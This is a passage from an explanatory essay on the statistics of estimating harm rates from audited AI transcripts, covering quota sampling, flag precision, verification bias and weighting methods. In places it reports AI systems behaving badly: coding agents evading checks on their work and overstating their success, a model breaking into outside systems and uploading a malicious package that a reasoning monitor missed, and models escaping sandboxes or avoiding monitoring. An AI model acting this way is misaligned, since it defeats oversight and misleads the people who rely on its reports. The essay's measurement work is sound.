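The experiment did not settle the argument. Marsh and Scarbrough, in *Testing Nine Hypotheses about Quota Sampling*, call it pioneering but say that British researchers then largely stopped making such comparisons. Market research agencies mostly kept to quotas, while academics and government statisticians preferred random samples. Later work suggests that no single comparison could have settled the argument. In their study of a student society, Yang and Banamah found signs that the gap between the two methods depended on the survey's topic. A quota sample that is accurate on one topic may therefore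 be inaccurate on another.

### Vaccination surveys in 2021

US surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in 2021 also failed, though they used volunteers rather than quotas. With about 250,000 responses a week, they overstated the share of people vaccinated by 17 percentage points. Ardilly cites vaccine uptake and the 1936 election as examples of selection bias that a larger sample does not reduce.

If the true share was about half, a random sample of nine people would typically be wrong by about 17 points. So the 250,000 weekly responses estimated the national rate about as accurately as nine random responses would have, which is the effect Meng's identity describes.

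## How auditors fill quotas of transcripts

Quota interviewers choose people on doorsteps, while auditors choose transcripts by searching a database, skimming the results or asking an AI agent for examples. At several points, the auditor who found 620 harmful transcripts in 2,000 (31%) could have lost track of how likely each transcript was to be included.

| Step | What happens | Effect on inclusion probabilities |
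|---|---|---|
| Export | The company hands over part of its traffic | Zero for whatever it leaves out |
| Filter | Someone removes short, private or unreadable transcripts | Zero for whatever they remove |
| Label | A classifier sorts the transcripts into categories | No loss if the auditor records the size of each category |
| Set targets | The auditor decides how many transcripts to read per category | No loss |
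| Choose | A reviewer or an AI agent searches, skims and picks | Unknown from here on |
| Discard | The reviewer swaps dull or confusing transcripts for others | Unknown, and harder to reconstruct if nobody records the swaps |
| Grade | A person or a language model decides which transcripts are harmful | No change unless the grader drops undecided cases |
| Report | The auditor pools the categories into one percentage | The percentage ignores even the differences that the auditor knows about |

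Exports and filters are a smaller problem than reviewers choosing transcripts by judgment. If a company leaves out its business customers' transcripts, a random sample of the rest still gives a valid estimate of the rate among those that remain. But when a reviewer picks the transcripts, the percentage is only certain to hold for the ones the reviewer read.

### Searching and skimming

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives practical advice on choosing what to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led the work. The guide covers records of chatbot conversations and agent sessions, and one of its early steps is to read some transcripts by hand.

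For this step, Dubois and colleagues accept either random or "strategic" samples. A strategic sample might include transcripts of different lengths, transcripts with borderline scores, or agent runs that finished suspiciously quickly. They also advise over-sampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up only 5% of conversations. Readers can cover more material by reading only the start and end of some transcripts.

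These are sensible ways to learn what a log contains, but they make auditors much more likely to read some transcripts than others. For example, an auditor who skims the start and end of a long session is more likely to find harm there than in the middle.

A keyword search can give some transcripts no chance of being selected. In the guide's worked example, the researchers suspected that models were refusing to carry out parts of a cybersecurity test. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases. Further reading turned up clear refusals that contained no obvious keywords. Anyone filling a quota from the search results would have missed those refusals.

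Dubois and colleagues write that exploratory reading alone cannot establish rigorous evidence and that statistical analysis has to follow. In their later steps, researchers turn what they noticed into a precise question, build an automated scanner for it, and check the scanner against human labels. To avoid cherry-picking, Dubois and colleagues recommend reporting statistics for the whole population of transcripts and using individual examples only as illustrations.

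The guide does not explain how to weight an over-sampled category back to its real share of the log. A team that over-sampled as the guide advises and then counted harmful transcripts would get an inflated percentage. Running the scanner on every transcript would avoid the selection problem, but the scanner's mistakes would affect the result.

### Asking an AI agent for examples

An auditor might tell an AI agent to find 50 examples of each category of harm. The agent tries search terms, opens promising transcripts, rejects some and stops when it has 50 for each category. Although a program chooses the transcripts, it still chooses them by judgment.

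Suppose a log contains 60 transcripts with one kind of harm and 6,000 with another. If the auditor asks for 50 of each, a successful agent returns 50 of each. Finding only 12 of the first kind would be weak evidence that this harm is rare, but the agent might also have searched badly.

The auditor could get a stratified random sample by telling the agent to run a random-number generator on the list of transcripts in each category and read the ones the generator selects. Making the agent's search exactly repeatable would not help, because each transcript would then have an inclusion probability of either 1 or 0, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator requires every probability to be above zero.

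### Collections with people missing

Researchers outside AI companies often have to use whatever transcripts they can get, so part of the selection happens before they start. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. Some of their data came from conversations donated by users of the commercial products Character.AI and Replika. The researchers warn of self-selection bias, because users chose what to share.

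They then removed roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity and conversations too short to be meaningful. This left 145 of the 553 donated transcripts. The filter affected transcripts from the two products very differently.

| | Donated | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 496 | 98 | 20% |
| Replika | 57 | 47 | 82% |

A percentage calculated from the remaining Character.AI transcripts would describe a fifth of what some volunteers chose to share. Chu and colleagues are careful to treat contrasts between the products as differences between datasets and settings, not as properties of the products alone.

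A large collection can also depend heavily on a few people. In August 2026, researchers used a language model to judge 8,600 coding-agent sessions from a public collection and their own internal use. In the public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening or evading checks on its work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success.

Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user had given explicit review rules that the agents could break. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 1% instead of 1.9%. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to evade. These percentages describe the collected sessions, and the rate for coding agents in general could be quite different.

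Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, filtered their transcripts before sampling them at random. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in exchange for letting the collectors publish their conversations. They started with 478,498 English conversations and removed those in which the model refused immediately and those labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They then drew 100,000 of the rest.

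A language model grading these conversations found some kind of failure in 63% of them, from wrong answers to replies that missed the user's goal. Because the conversations were drawn at random, this is a fair estimate of how often the grader would find failures in the filtered collection, but not in everything people do with chatbots. The estimate is also out of date. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-turn requests, the failure rates were considerably lower.

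Leaving out adversarial and explicit conversations made sense for a study of ordinary failures, but it would seriously distort an audit of harm. Suppose an auditor removes 5,000 transcripts from the example log as adversarial, and 1,500 of them are harmful. The remaining 995,000 contain 2,490 harmful transcripts, a rate of 0.25% instead of 0.399%. Even a random sample of the remaining transcripts would estimate the lower rate.

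### Percentages from chosen prompts

Some published percentages come from prompts that testers chose, not from transcripts of ordinary use. For example, NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* uses ten false claims that are spreading online. Testers put each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts. Ten chatbots give 300 answers, so 35% is about 105 of them.

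The design resembles a quota sample, with ten places for each type of user. It shows that chatbots repeat falsehoods under these conditions, but readers can easily mistake the result for the share of all chatbot answers that are false. The press release limits the 35% to questions about controversial news topics, but its headline refers only to "Falsehoods in the News". The title of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) does not mention news.

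Others also repeated the figure without the limit. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) said that leading chatbots now give false or misleading information "up to 40% of the time". The same page lists a Spanish headline from Euronews saying that AI chatbots spread falsehoods in one of every three answers.

Critics have objected that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some real users have agendas and some try to spread propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but NewsGuard would also need to know how often real users send each type of prompt to estimate the rate of falsehoods in ordinary use.

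Suppose auditors test a chatbot on ten false claims, and it repeats them in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to leading questions and 65% of answers to malicious requests. If the auditors use equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35%. If real questions about these claims were 90% neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, the rate would be about 12%. That figure would still cover only questions about the ten claims, and people ask chatbots about many other things.

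The choice of questions can greatly change the result. Euronews (2025) reported that the French company Mistral's chatbot scored 37% in NewsGuard's test, the same as the year before. The newspaper *Les Echos* had earlier reported that the chatbot repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French.

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false narratives pushed by China, Iran and Russia. NPR wrote in the headline of *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". NewsGuard had reported a figure of more than 28% for its own January test in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The difference in tone could reflect the questions, the dates or changes in the products.

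Chosen prompts are better suited to tracking change, if the testers keep the difficulty about the same. Even then, whether a system seems to improve depends on what they count. In August 2024, the chatbots NewsGuard tested declined to answer 31% of prompts, and a year later they declined none. The share of prompts that drew a false answer rose from 18% to 35%, but the share answered without repeating the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

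OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations kept its scores on difficult tests separate from its estimates for ordinary use.

### The rule in financial auditing

Financial auditors have a rule about this problem. They cannot check every invoice in a large company, and they often want to look at the suspicious ones first. The relevant International Standards on Auditing are ISA 500, on audit evidence, and ISA 530, on sampling. National regulators, including Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publish their own versions.

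Under the FRC's *ISA UK 500 Updated September 2025* (2025), an auditor can examine every item, select specific items or take an audit sample. The auditor might select items that are large or "suspicious, unusual, particularly risk-prone". According to the guidance, selecting specific items is often efficient, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population" and are not evidence about the items the auditor did not examine.

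Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, describes an auditor who selects all sales above S$10,000. If 5% of those sales contain errors, the auditor has learned nothing about the error rate among smaller sales. An auditor who picks alarming transcripts is also selecting specific items, so the 31% applies only to the 2,000 transcripts selected.

ISA 530 is less strict than survey statisticians would like. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025) requires every item to have a chance of selection, but the auditor needs to know that chance only for "statistical" sampling. In non-statistical sampling, the auditor may use judgment to choose items typical of the population and can then project the errors in the sample to the whole population.

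An auditor may select items "haphazardly", meaning without a structured method but while trying to avoid conscious bias. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) gives skipping items that are hard to find as an example of such bias, and rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling. It also says that a block of consecutive items is rarely a good basis for conclusions about the whole, because neighbouring items tend to be alike. The first 1,000 transcripts from a Monday morning would be such a block.

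Even if the standard used for company accounts permits an auditor to project a result from typical conversations chosen by judgment, that result can still be biased. Looking for typical conversations works badly when harm is rare. In the unflagged cell, 999 out of 1,000 transcripts are harmless, so a harmful one may look untypical, and the auditor may pass over it. The selection ratio would then be below 1 and the estimated harm rate too low.

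Financial auditors can also sometimes cover most of an account's value by checking its largest items. In an example from ISA 530, 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion about the other 10%, which may be too small to matter. The flagged transcripts in the example log cover a smaller share of the harm, because about a quarter of it is in unflagged transcripts.

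The IAASB, which sets the international auditing standards, is consulting on a revision of ISA 500 that may reword the rule on selected items (IAASB, 2026).

### Good uses of chosen transcripts

A single transcript can prove that a failure happens. If a company says its agent never deletes files without permission, one clear counterexample disproves this, however the auditor found it.

Chosen transcripts also give a minimum harm rate. The auditor in the example found 620 different harmful transcripts in the log, so the harm rate is at least 0.062% if the grader made no mistakes. The true rate is more than six times as high, but the minimum might be enough to justify action when the harm is severe.

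Searching by judgment is also a good way to find failures that nobody has thought to define. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

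In one case, a user asked ChatGPT in ambiguous terms for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all the data. A reviewer who saw only the code might not have noticed the mistake.

The search also found a message asking another person for a gift card, which may have been part of a scam. The language model had flagged the conversation because the user appeared distressed, and Sheahan calls the discovery fortunate. A search based on mood could miss many similar scams in which nobody sounds upset, so its count would be a poor estimate of how common they are.

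Once an auditor has found a new kind of failure by searching, they can define it and look for it in a random sample. Financial auditors do something similar under ISA 530. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or type of transaction, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to all of them.

Chosen transcripts are also useful for testing graders. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the example log would contain about four harmful ones, too few to measure how well a grader detects harm. Sheahan's test set therefore contained a larger share of problem behaviour than ordinary traffic does. Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing test cases from every category that a scanner uses, including transcripts where it detected nothing.

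Some results from such a test apply to the log better than others. A grader might, for example, catch 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones as harmful.

| | Test set | Unflagged part of the example log |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 500 | 990 |
| Harmless transcripts | 500 | 989,010 |
| Harmful transcripts marked | 450 | 891 |
| Harmless transcripts marked | 5 | about 9,890 |
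| Share of marks that are correct | 99% | 8% |

The 90% and the 1% can apply to the log if the test transcripts are typical of the log's harmful and harmless transcripts, but the 99% cannot, because it depends on half the test set being harmful. If the auditor filled the test set with blatant cases, the 90% would probably be too high as well.

Chu and colleagues tested their grader on 300 exchanges chosen to cover different categories. It identified only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user to outside help, but the replies it did put in this category usually belonged there. The researchers therefore treat their figures for how often the chatbots gave such replies as lower bounds.

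## What flagged transcripts leave out

An auditor could let a computer choose which transcripts to read and still miss the harm rate, by having it draw only from the flagged ones. Every harmful transcript either carries a flag or does not, so the harm rate has two parts:

harm rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × miss rate.

The flag rate is the share of all transcripts that carry a flag. For the example log, the sum is

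0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00300 + 0.00099 = 0.00399, or 0.399%.

A company can get the flag rate by counting flags. It can then read a random sample of 1,000 flagged transcripts to estimate the precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, to within about three percentage points. Multiplying the two gives the flagged part of the harm rate, 0.30 percentage points. The other 0.099 points come from the 990 harmful transcripts without a flag, about a quarter of all 3,990 harmful transcripts. The company cannot learn anything about those 990 by reading more flagged transcripts.

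An auditor who has read only flagged transcripts doesn't know that the missing part is a quarter. A random sample of 1,000 flagged transcripts from any of the logs below would contain about 300 harmful ones.

| Miss rate | Harmful transcripts without a flag | Harm rate | Share of harmful transcripts with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 0.31% | 97% |
| 0.1% (the example log) | 990 | 0.399% | 75% |
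| 1% | 9,900 | 1.29% | 23% |

Because 99% of the log is unflagged, a miss rate of only 0.3% would put as much harm outside the flags as inside them.

### How much a search can miss

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures from a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing rather than customers' use. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

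How reassuring this is depends on the miss rate among the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag. That rate is probably very low for this harm, because a model that attacks an outside system usually leaves an address in the transcript. The same scan would be nearly useless for finding conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

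Flags can also miss unusually serious harm. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one that concerned the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor wrongly found no real harm because the model's reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation.

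Sometimes there are no flags at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges. Any harmful exchange would have gone unflagged, so the absence of flags is no evidence that the harm rate was low.

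### Changing the threshold

A classifier typically gives each transcript a score, and the company flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more transcripts, but the extra flags are usually less reliable. The table shows how this might work in the example log.

| Threshold | Flagged | Harmful and flagged | Precision | Miss rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | 0.26% | 0.399% |
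| Original | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 0.10% | 0.399% |
| Low | 50,000 | 3,500 | 7% | 0.05% | 0.399% |

These are the same million transcripts each time, so the model's behaviour has not changed. But if the company moved from the high threshold to the low one, it would flag 25 times as many transcripts and confirm two and a half times as many harmful ones. Someone tracking those counts might conclude that the model had become much more dangerous, while someone tracking precision, which would fall from 70% to 7%, might conclude that it had become much safer.

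Adding a new detector has a similar effect. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Most came from comparing files with known images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material. Without the classifier, the total would have been about 13% lower, even if users had uploaded the same files.

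Meta loosened its enforcement in early 2025 to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that in many policy areas the company then acted on less content and found a smaller share of it before a user reported it. But according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta said that prevalence, which measures how much harmful content people saw, "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas". The prevalence of violent and graphic content, one of two exceptions, rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%.

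On social media, looser enforcement can increase harm because posts that the company doesn't remove stay visible. Meta said its effort to reduce enforcement mistakes was one reason for the rise in violent content. A flag that only marks a finished conversation doesn't affect what users see, so changing its threshold changes how many conversations are flagged but not how much harm occurs.

### Verification bias

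Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias, when they evaluate a test but mainly check for the disease in people who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so researchers learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

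They illustrate the effect with an invented study in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers among all patients with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers among patients who had a biopsy, which suggests a sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) of 91%. A correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 assumes that the biopsied patients with each scan result are typical of everyone with that result. With this correction, an estimated 117 of all 500 patients had cancer and the scan detected 67 of them, a sensitivity of 57%. The estimated share of patients with cancer also falls, from 48% of those biopsied to 23% of all 500.

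The correction depends heavily on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. A 2004 study by Dannecker and colleagues reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, but a single missed case would have reduced that to 70%. In simulations of screening 5,000 people, of whom only a tenth had the definitive test, the corrected measure of accuracy was about as imprecise as one from 100 people who all had it.

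In the example log, the flags have a sensitivity of 75%, but an auditor who reads only flagged transcripts will never see the harmful ones that weren't flagged. Randomly checking unflagged transcripts makes it possible to correct for this, but one or two harmful transcripts can change the result substantially. If a check of 1,000 unflagged transcripts found no harmful ones, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. If it found one, the estimate would be 75%, and if it found two, 60%.

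Begg and Greenes's method also requires that only the test result affects who gets checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values are unbiased under this condition. One of these, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, is the medical equivalent of precision. If doctors also use other information about patients to decide whom to check, the predictive values can be biased too. The auditor who chose flagged transcripts by judgment and found 600 harmful ones in 1,000 therefore did not even have a valid estimate of precision.

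### Choosing by outcome

An auditor might instead collect harmful transcripts on purpose, along with harmless ones for comparison. Similarly, in a case-control study, medical researchers recruit people who have a disease and people who don't, then compare the two groups. If they recruit 500 of each, half the participants have the disease, whether it affects one person in ten or one in a million. The teaching text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* notes that such a sample gives no information about how likely people were to have the disease in the first place.

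It can still show what is associated with the disease. Suppose that 60% of harmful transcripts in the example log are long, compared with 20% of harmless ones, and that the auditor somehow has random samples of 500 harmful and 500 harmless transcripts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, long | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Sample, short | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Log, long | 2,394 | 199,202 | 1.2% |
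| Log, short | 1,596 | 796,808 | 0.2% |

The shares of harmful transcripts in the sample are far too high, but the odds ratio is the same as in the whole log. In the sample, the odds of harm are 300/100 = 3 for long transcripts and 200/400 = 0.5 for short ones, which gives an odds ratio of 6. Every harmful transcript was about 250 times as likely to enter the sample as a harmless one. This multiplies the odds of harm by about 250 for both long and short transcripts, so the factor cancels in the odds ratio.

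Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, extended this to logistic regression, a model that relates the odds of an outcome to several characteristics at once. They showed that researchers can get valid odds ratios by analysing a case-control study as if they had followed people over time to see who became ill.

The method is also useful outside medicine. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) applied it to wars. Their data had 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were of pairs at war. They recommend collecting details on all the wars and on a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save about 99% of the variable cost of data collection.

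To turn the results into actual probabilities, researchers have to correct the model's constant term, which sets the overall level of risk. King and Zeng subtract

ln[((1 − *τ*)/*τ*) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))],

where *τ* is the share of cases in the population and *ȳ* is their share in the sample. The quantity inside the square brackets is the selection ratio. For the example log, *τ* is 0.00399 and *ȳ* is 0.5, which gives about 250. Dividing the sample's odds of 3 for long transcripts by 250 gives 0.012, which is the correct risk of about 1.2%.

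King and Zeng could get *τ* because historians have lists of all the wars. In a transcript audit, *τ* is the harm rate, so the auditor would need to know the harm rate already to make the correction. One source King and Zeng suggest for *τ* is a random sample of the population that records only the outcome.

Choosing transcripts by a close sign of harm, such as a flag, has nearly the same effect. Suppose the number of flagged transcripts in next month's log doubles to 20,000, while the log's size, the precision and the miss rate stay the same. The harm rate rises from 0.399% to about 0.70%. But an auditor who again reads 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts, even if they are chosen at random within each group, will again find about 301 harmful ones, and without the new flag count would see no change.

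Even the odds ratios can be wrong if the cases and the comparison group come from different places. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with people without the disease drawn from the whole population. The two groups differ partly because the patients sought medical care. Similarly, if an auditor takes harmful transcripts from user reports and harmless ones from the whole log, anything that makes people more likely to report a conversation could look like a cause of harm.

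### Harms that users don't report

User reports are especially incomplete when users want the harmful material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest measures this separately from user reports because many harms are under-reported, and some users don't report content they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports.

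The problem could be worse for chatbots, because the conversation often involves only one person. Someone who gets help running a scam has no reason to complain, and someone whose delusion the chatbot confirmed may think the answer was excellent. Others may recognise the harm but want to keep the conversation private.

Suppose a chatbot helps with a scam in 1,000 conversations and insults the user in another 1,000. If users report 0.1% of the scam conversations and 5% of the insulting ones, the company receives one report about scams and 50 about insults. Insults then look 50 times as common as scams in the reports, although the two are equally frequent.

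The US Food and Drug Administration warns of the same limit in the reports it collects about problems with medical devices. Its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* explains that these reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is, because people may under-report problems and because the agency doesn't know how often people use the devices. Better reporting of problems would not show how often people use the devices.

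### Incident counts without a denominator

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, all found during training or evaluation, according to ABC News (*OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment) or trying to avoid monitoring (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026).

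OpenAI had published six selected cases, whereas the figure of tens of thousands covered everything under investigation at two companies. The increase therefore does not mean that the models had begun to misbehave more often. Mills's sources expected the total to keep growing, which could happen simply because investigators searched more transcripts or counted milder behaviour.

The larger figure combines incidents from real use with incidents from internal tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. It also includes both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, most of which were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The figure suggests that there were many undisclosed cases to investigate, and Mills argues that it indicates a problem far more complex than the public knew, but it can't show how often a model misbehaves.

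Calculating a rate would require a count of all the occasions when such incidents could have happened. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 incidents in 300,000 runs, the rate would be 10%. If there were 30,000 in the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, it would be about 0.006%. Neither is a valid estimate, because the incidents came from more than one company and included real use as well as tests.

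Mills also cites a figure with a matching denominator: Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic designed these tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. Like NewsGuard's percentages from chosen prompts, the 1.5% is not a rate for ordinary use.

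## Weighting a quota sample by category size

The auditor who found that 31% of the chosen transcripts were harmful can correct for the unequal quotas by weighting each cell according to its size in the log. This lowers the estimate to 2.58%, which is still about 6.5 times the true rate of 0.399%.

### Post-stratification

The simplest correction is called post-stratification. The auditor takes the share of harmful transcripts in each cell of the sample, multiplies it by the cell's share of the log, and adds up the results:

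estimated harm rate = sum of (*N*ⱼ / *N*) × *p*ⱼ over all cells,

where *N*ⱼ is the number of transcripts in cell *j* of the log, *N* is the size of the whole log, and *p*ⱼ is the harmful share among the transcripts read from that cell.

| | Share of log | Harmful in the sample | Adds to the estimate | Should add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 60% | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |
| Unflagged | 99% | 2% | 1.98 points | 0.099 points |
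| Total | 100% | | 2.58% | 0.399% |

Most of the remaining error comes from the unflagged cell.

The calculation gives each flagged transcript in the sample a weight of 10 and each unflagged one a weight of 990. Those weights would be right if a computer had drawn the transcripts at random within each category. But this auditor chose one in five of the harmful flagged transcripts and one in 49.5 of the harmful unflagged ones, so each harmful transcript in the sample should have a weight of 5 if it was flagged and 49.5 if it wasn't. With those weights, the estimate is 600 × 5 + 20 × 49.5 = 3,990 harmful transcripts, which is the true number. Nobody could calculate these weights in a real audit, because nobody would know what fraction of the harmful transcripts in each category the auditor had chosen.

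The usual margin of error does not reflect this problem, because it treats the transcripts from each cell as random draws and therefore measures only chance variation. The standard error of a post-stratified estimate is the square root of the sum of (*N*ⱼ/*N*)² × *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ, where *n*ⱼ is the number of transcripts read from cell *j*. Here it is 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 3.4% and excludes the true rate.

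### Raking

Post-stratification requires knowing the size of every cell. An outside auditor might know only that 1% of the log is flagged and 20% is agent sessions, not how many agent sessions are flagged. The usual solution is raking, in which the pollster adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats until they all match. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes raking as the standard weighting method at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and at many other pollsters.

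Suppose the auditor's 1,000 flagged transcripts include 600 agent sessions and the 1,000 unflagged ones include 500. The table shows how many logged transcripts each group represents after each adjustment.

| | Flagged, agent | Flagged, chat | Unflagged, agent | Unflagged, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 600 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| After matching the flag totals | 6,000 | 4,000 | 495,000 | 495,000 |
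| After matching the session totals | 2,395 | 6,413 | 197,605 | 793,587 |
| After matching the flag totals again | 2,719 | 7,281 | 197,367 | 792,633 |

After the first adjustment, agent sessions make up half of the weighted sample when they should make up a fifth. Correcting that reduces the flagged total to 8,808, so the auditor has to adjust for flags again. After that, the number of agent sessions is only 87 too high out of 200,000, and another round removes almost all of that error.

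Raking does not recover the real cell sizes. In the sample, the odds of being an agent session are 1.5 times as high for flagged transcripts as for unflagged ones, and raking does not change this ratio. If the auditor picked flagged agent sessions because they were more interesting to read, the figure of 2,719 is probably wrong. Knowing the size of each combination is better, and Ardilly and colleagues likewise recommend setting quotas for combinations of characteristics instead of for each one separately.

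Raking also doesn't correct for how auditors chose transcripts within a group. If 60% of the flagged transcripts and 2% of the unflagged ones in the sample are harmful, among both chats and agent sessions, the raked estimate is still 2.58%.

### Many small cells

Every added characteristic multiplies the number of cells, and soon most cells contain too few items to give a useful average. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues faced this problem in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), which used a poll on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells. With 345,858 respondents, they had about two people per cell.

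They used multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP). A regression model first estimates the outcome in every cell by adding up effects for each characteristic, such as living in Ohio or being over 65. The model assumes that the effects of different age groups, for example, come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. This pulls the estimate for a group with few respondents towards the average. They then weight the cell estimates by each cell's size in the population, as in ordinary post-stratification.

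As a simplified example, suppose an auditor has read three transcripts from a small cell and found one harmful, a raw share of 33%. The model predicts 2% from the cell's characteristics, and the auditor gives this prediction as much weight as 50 transcripts. The combined estimate is (1 + 50 × 0.02) / (3 + 50), or 3.8%. If the auditor had read 3,000 transcripts and found 1,000 harmful, the same prediction would lower the estimate only to 32.8%.

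MRP makes estimates for small cells more stable, but the model is fitted to the same transcripts that the auditor chose. If the auditor favoured harmful transcripts in every cell, all the cell estimates will be too high, and pulling them towards one another will not remove that bias.

### The model-based defence of quotas

Some statisticians have argued that how a sample was chosen need not matter. In the traditional theory of sampling, each transcript is either harmful or not, and only the selection of transcripts is random. The model-based view instead treats whether a transcript is harmful as random, with the same probability for every transcript in a cell, so any group of transcripts from the cell can be used to estimate that probability.

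Smith (1983), in *On the Validity of Inferences from Non‐Random Samples*, examined when researchers can ignore non-random selection, especially for post-stratification and quota sampling. Deville later used this approach in one of his two models of quota surveys. He assumed that each person's answer is the average for their cell plus a random deviation, and that the deviations are unrelated to who enters the sample. Under these assumptions, the post-stratified estimator is the best linear unbiased estimator.

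Ardilly illustrates the idea with housework. If the time people spend on it depends only on sex, age and employment, a survey with the right quotas for those three can still give the right average even if most of its respondents are single, live in the country and have little education.

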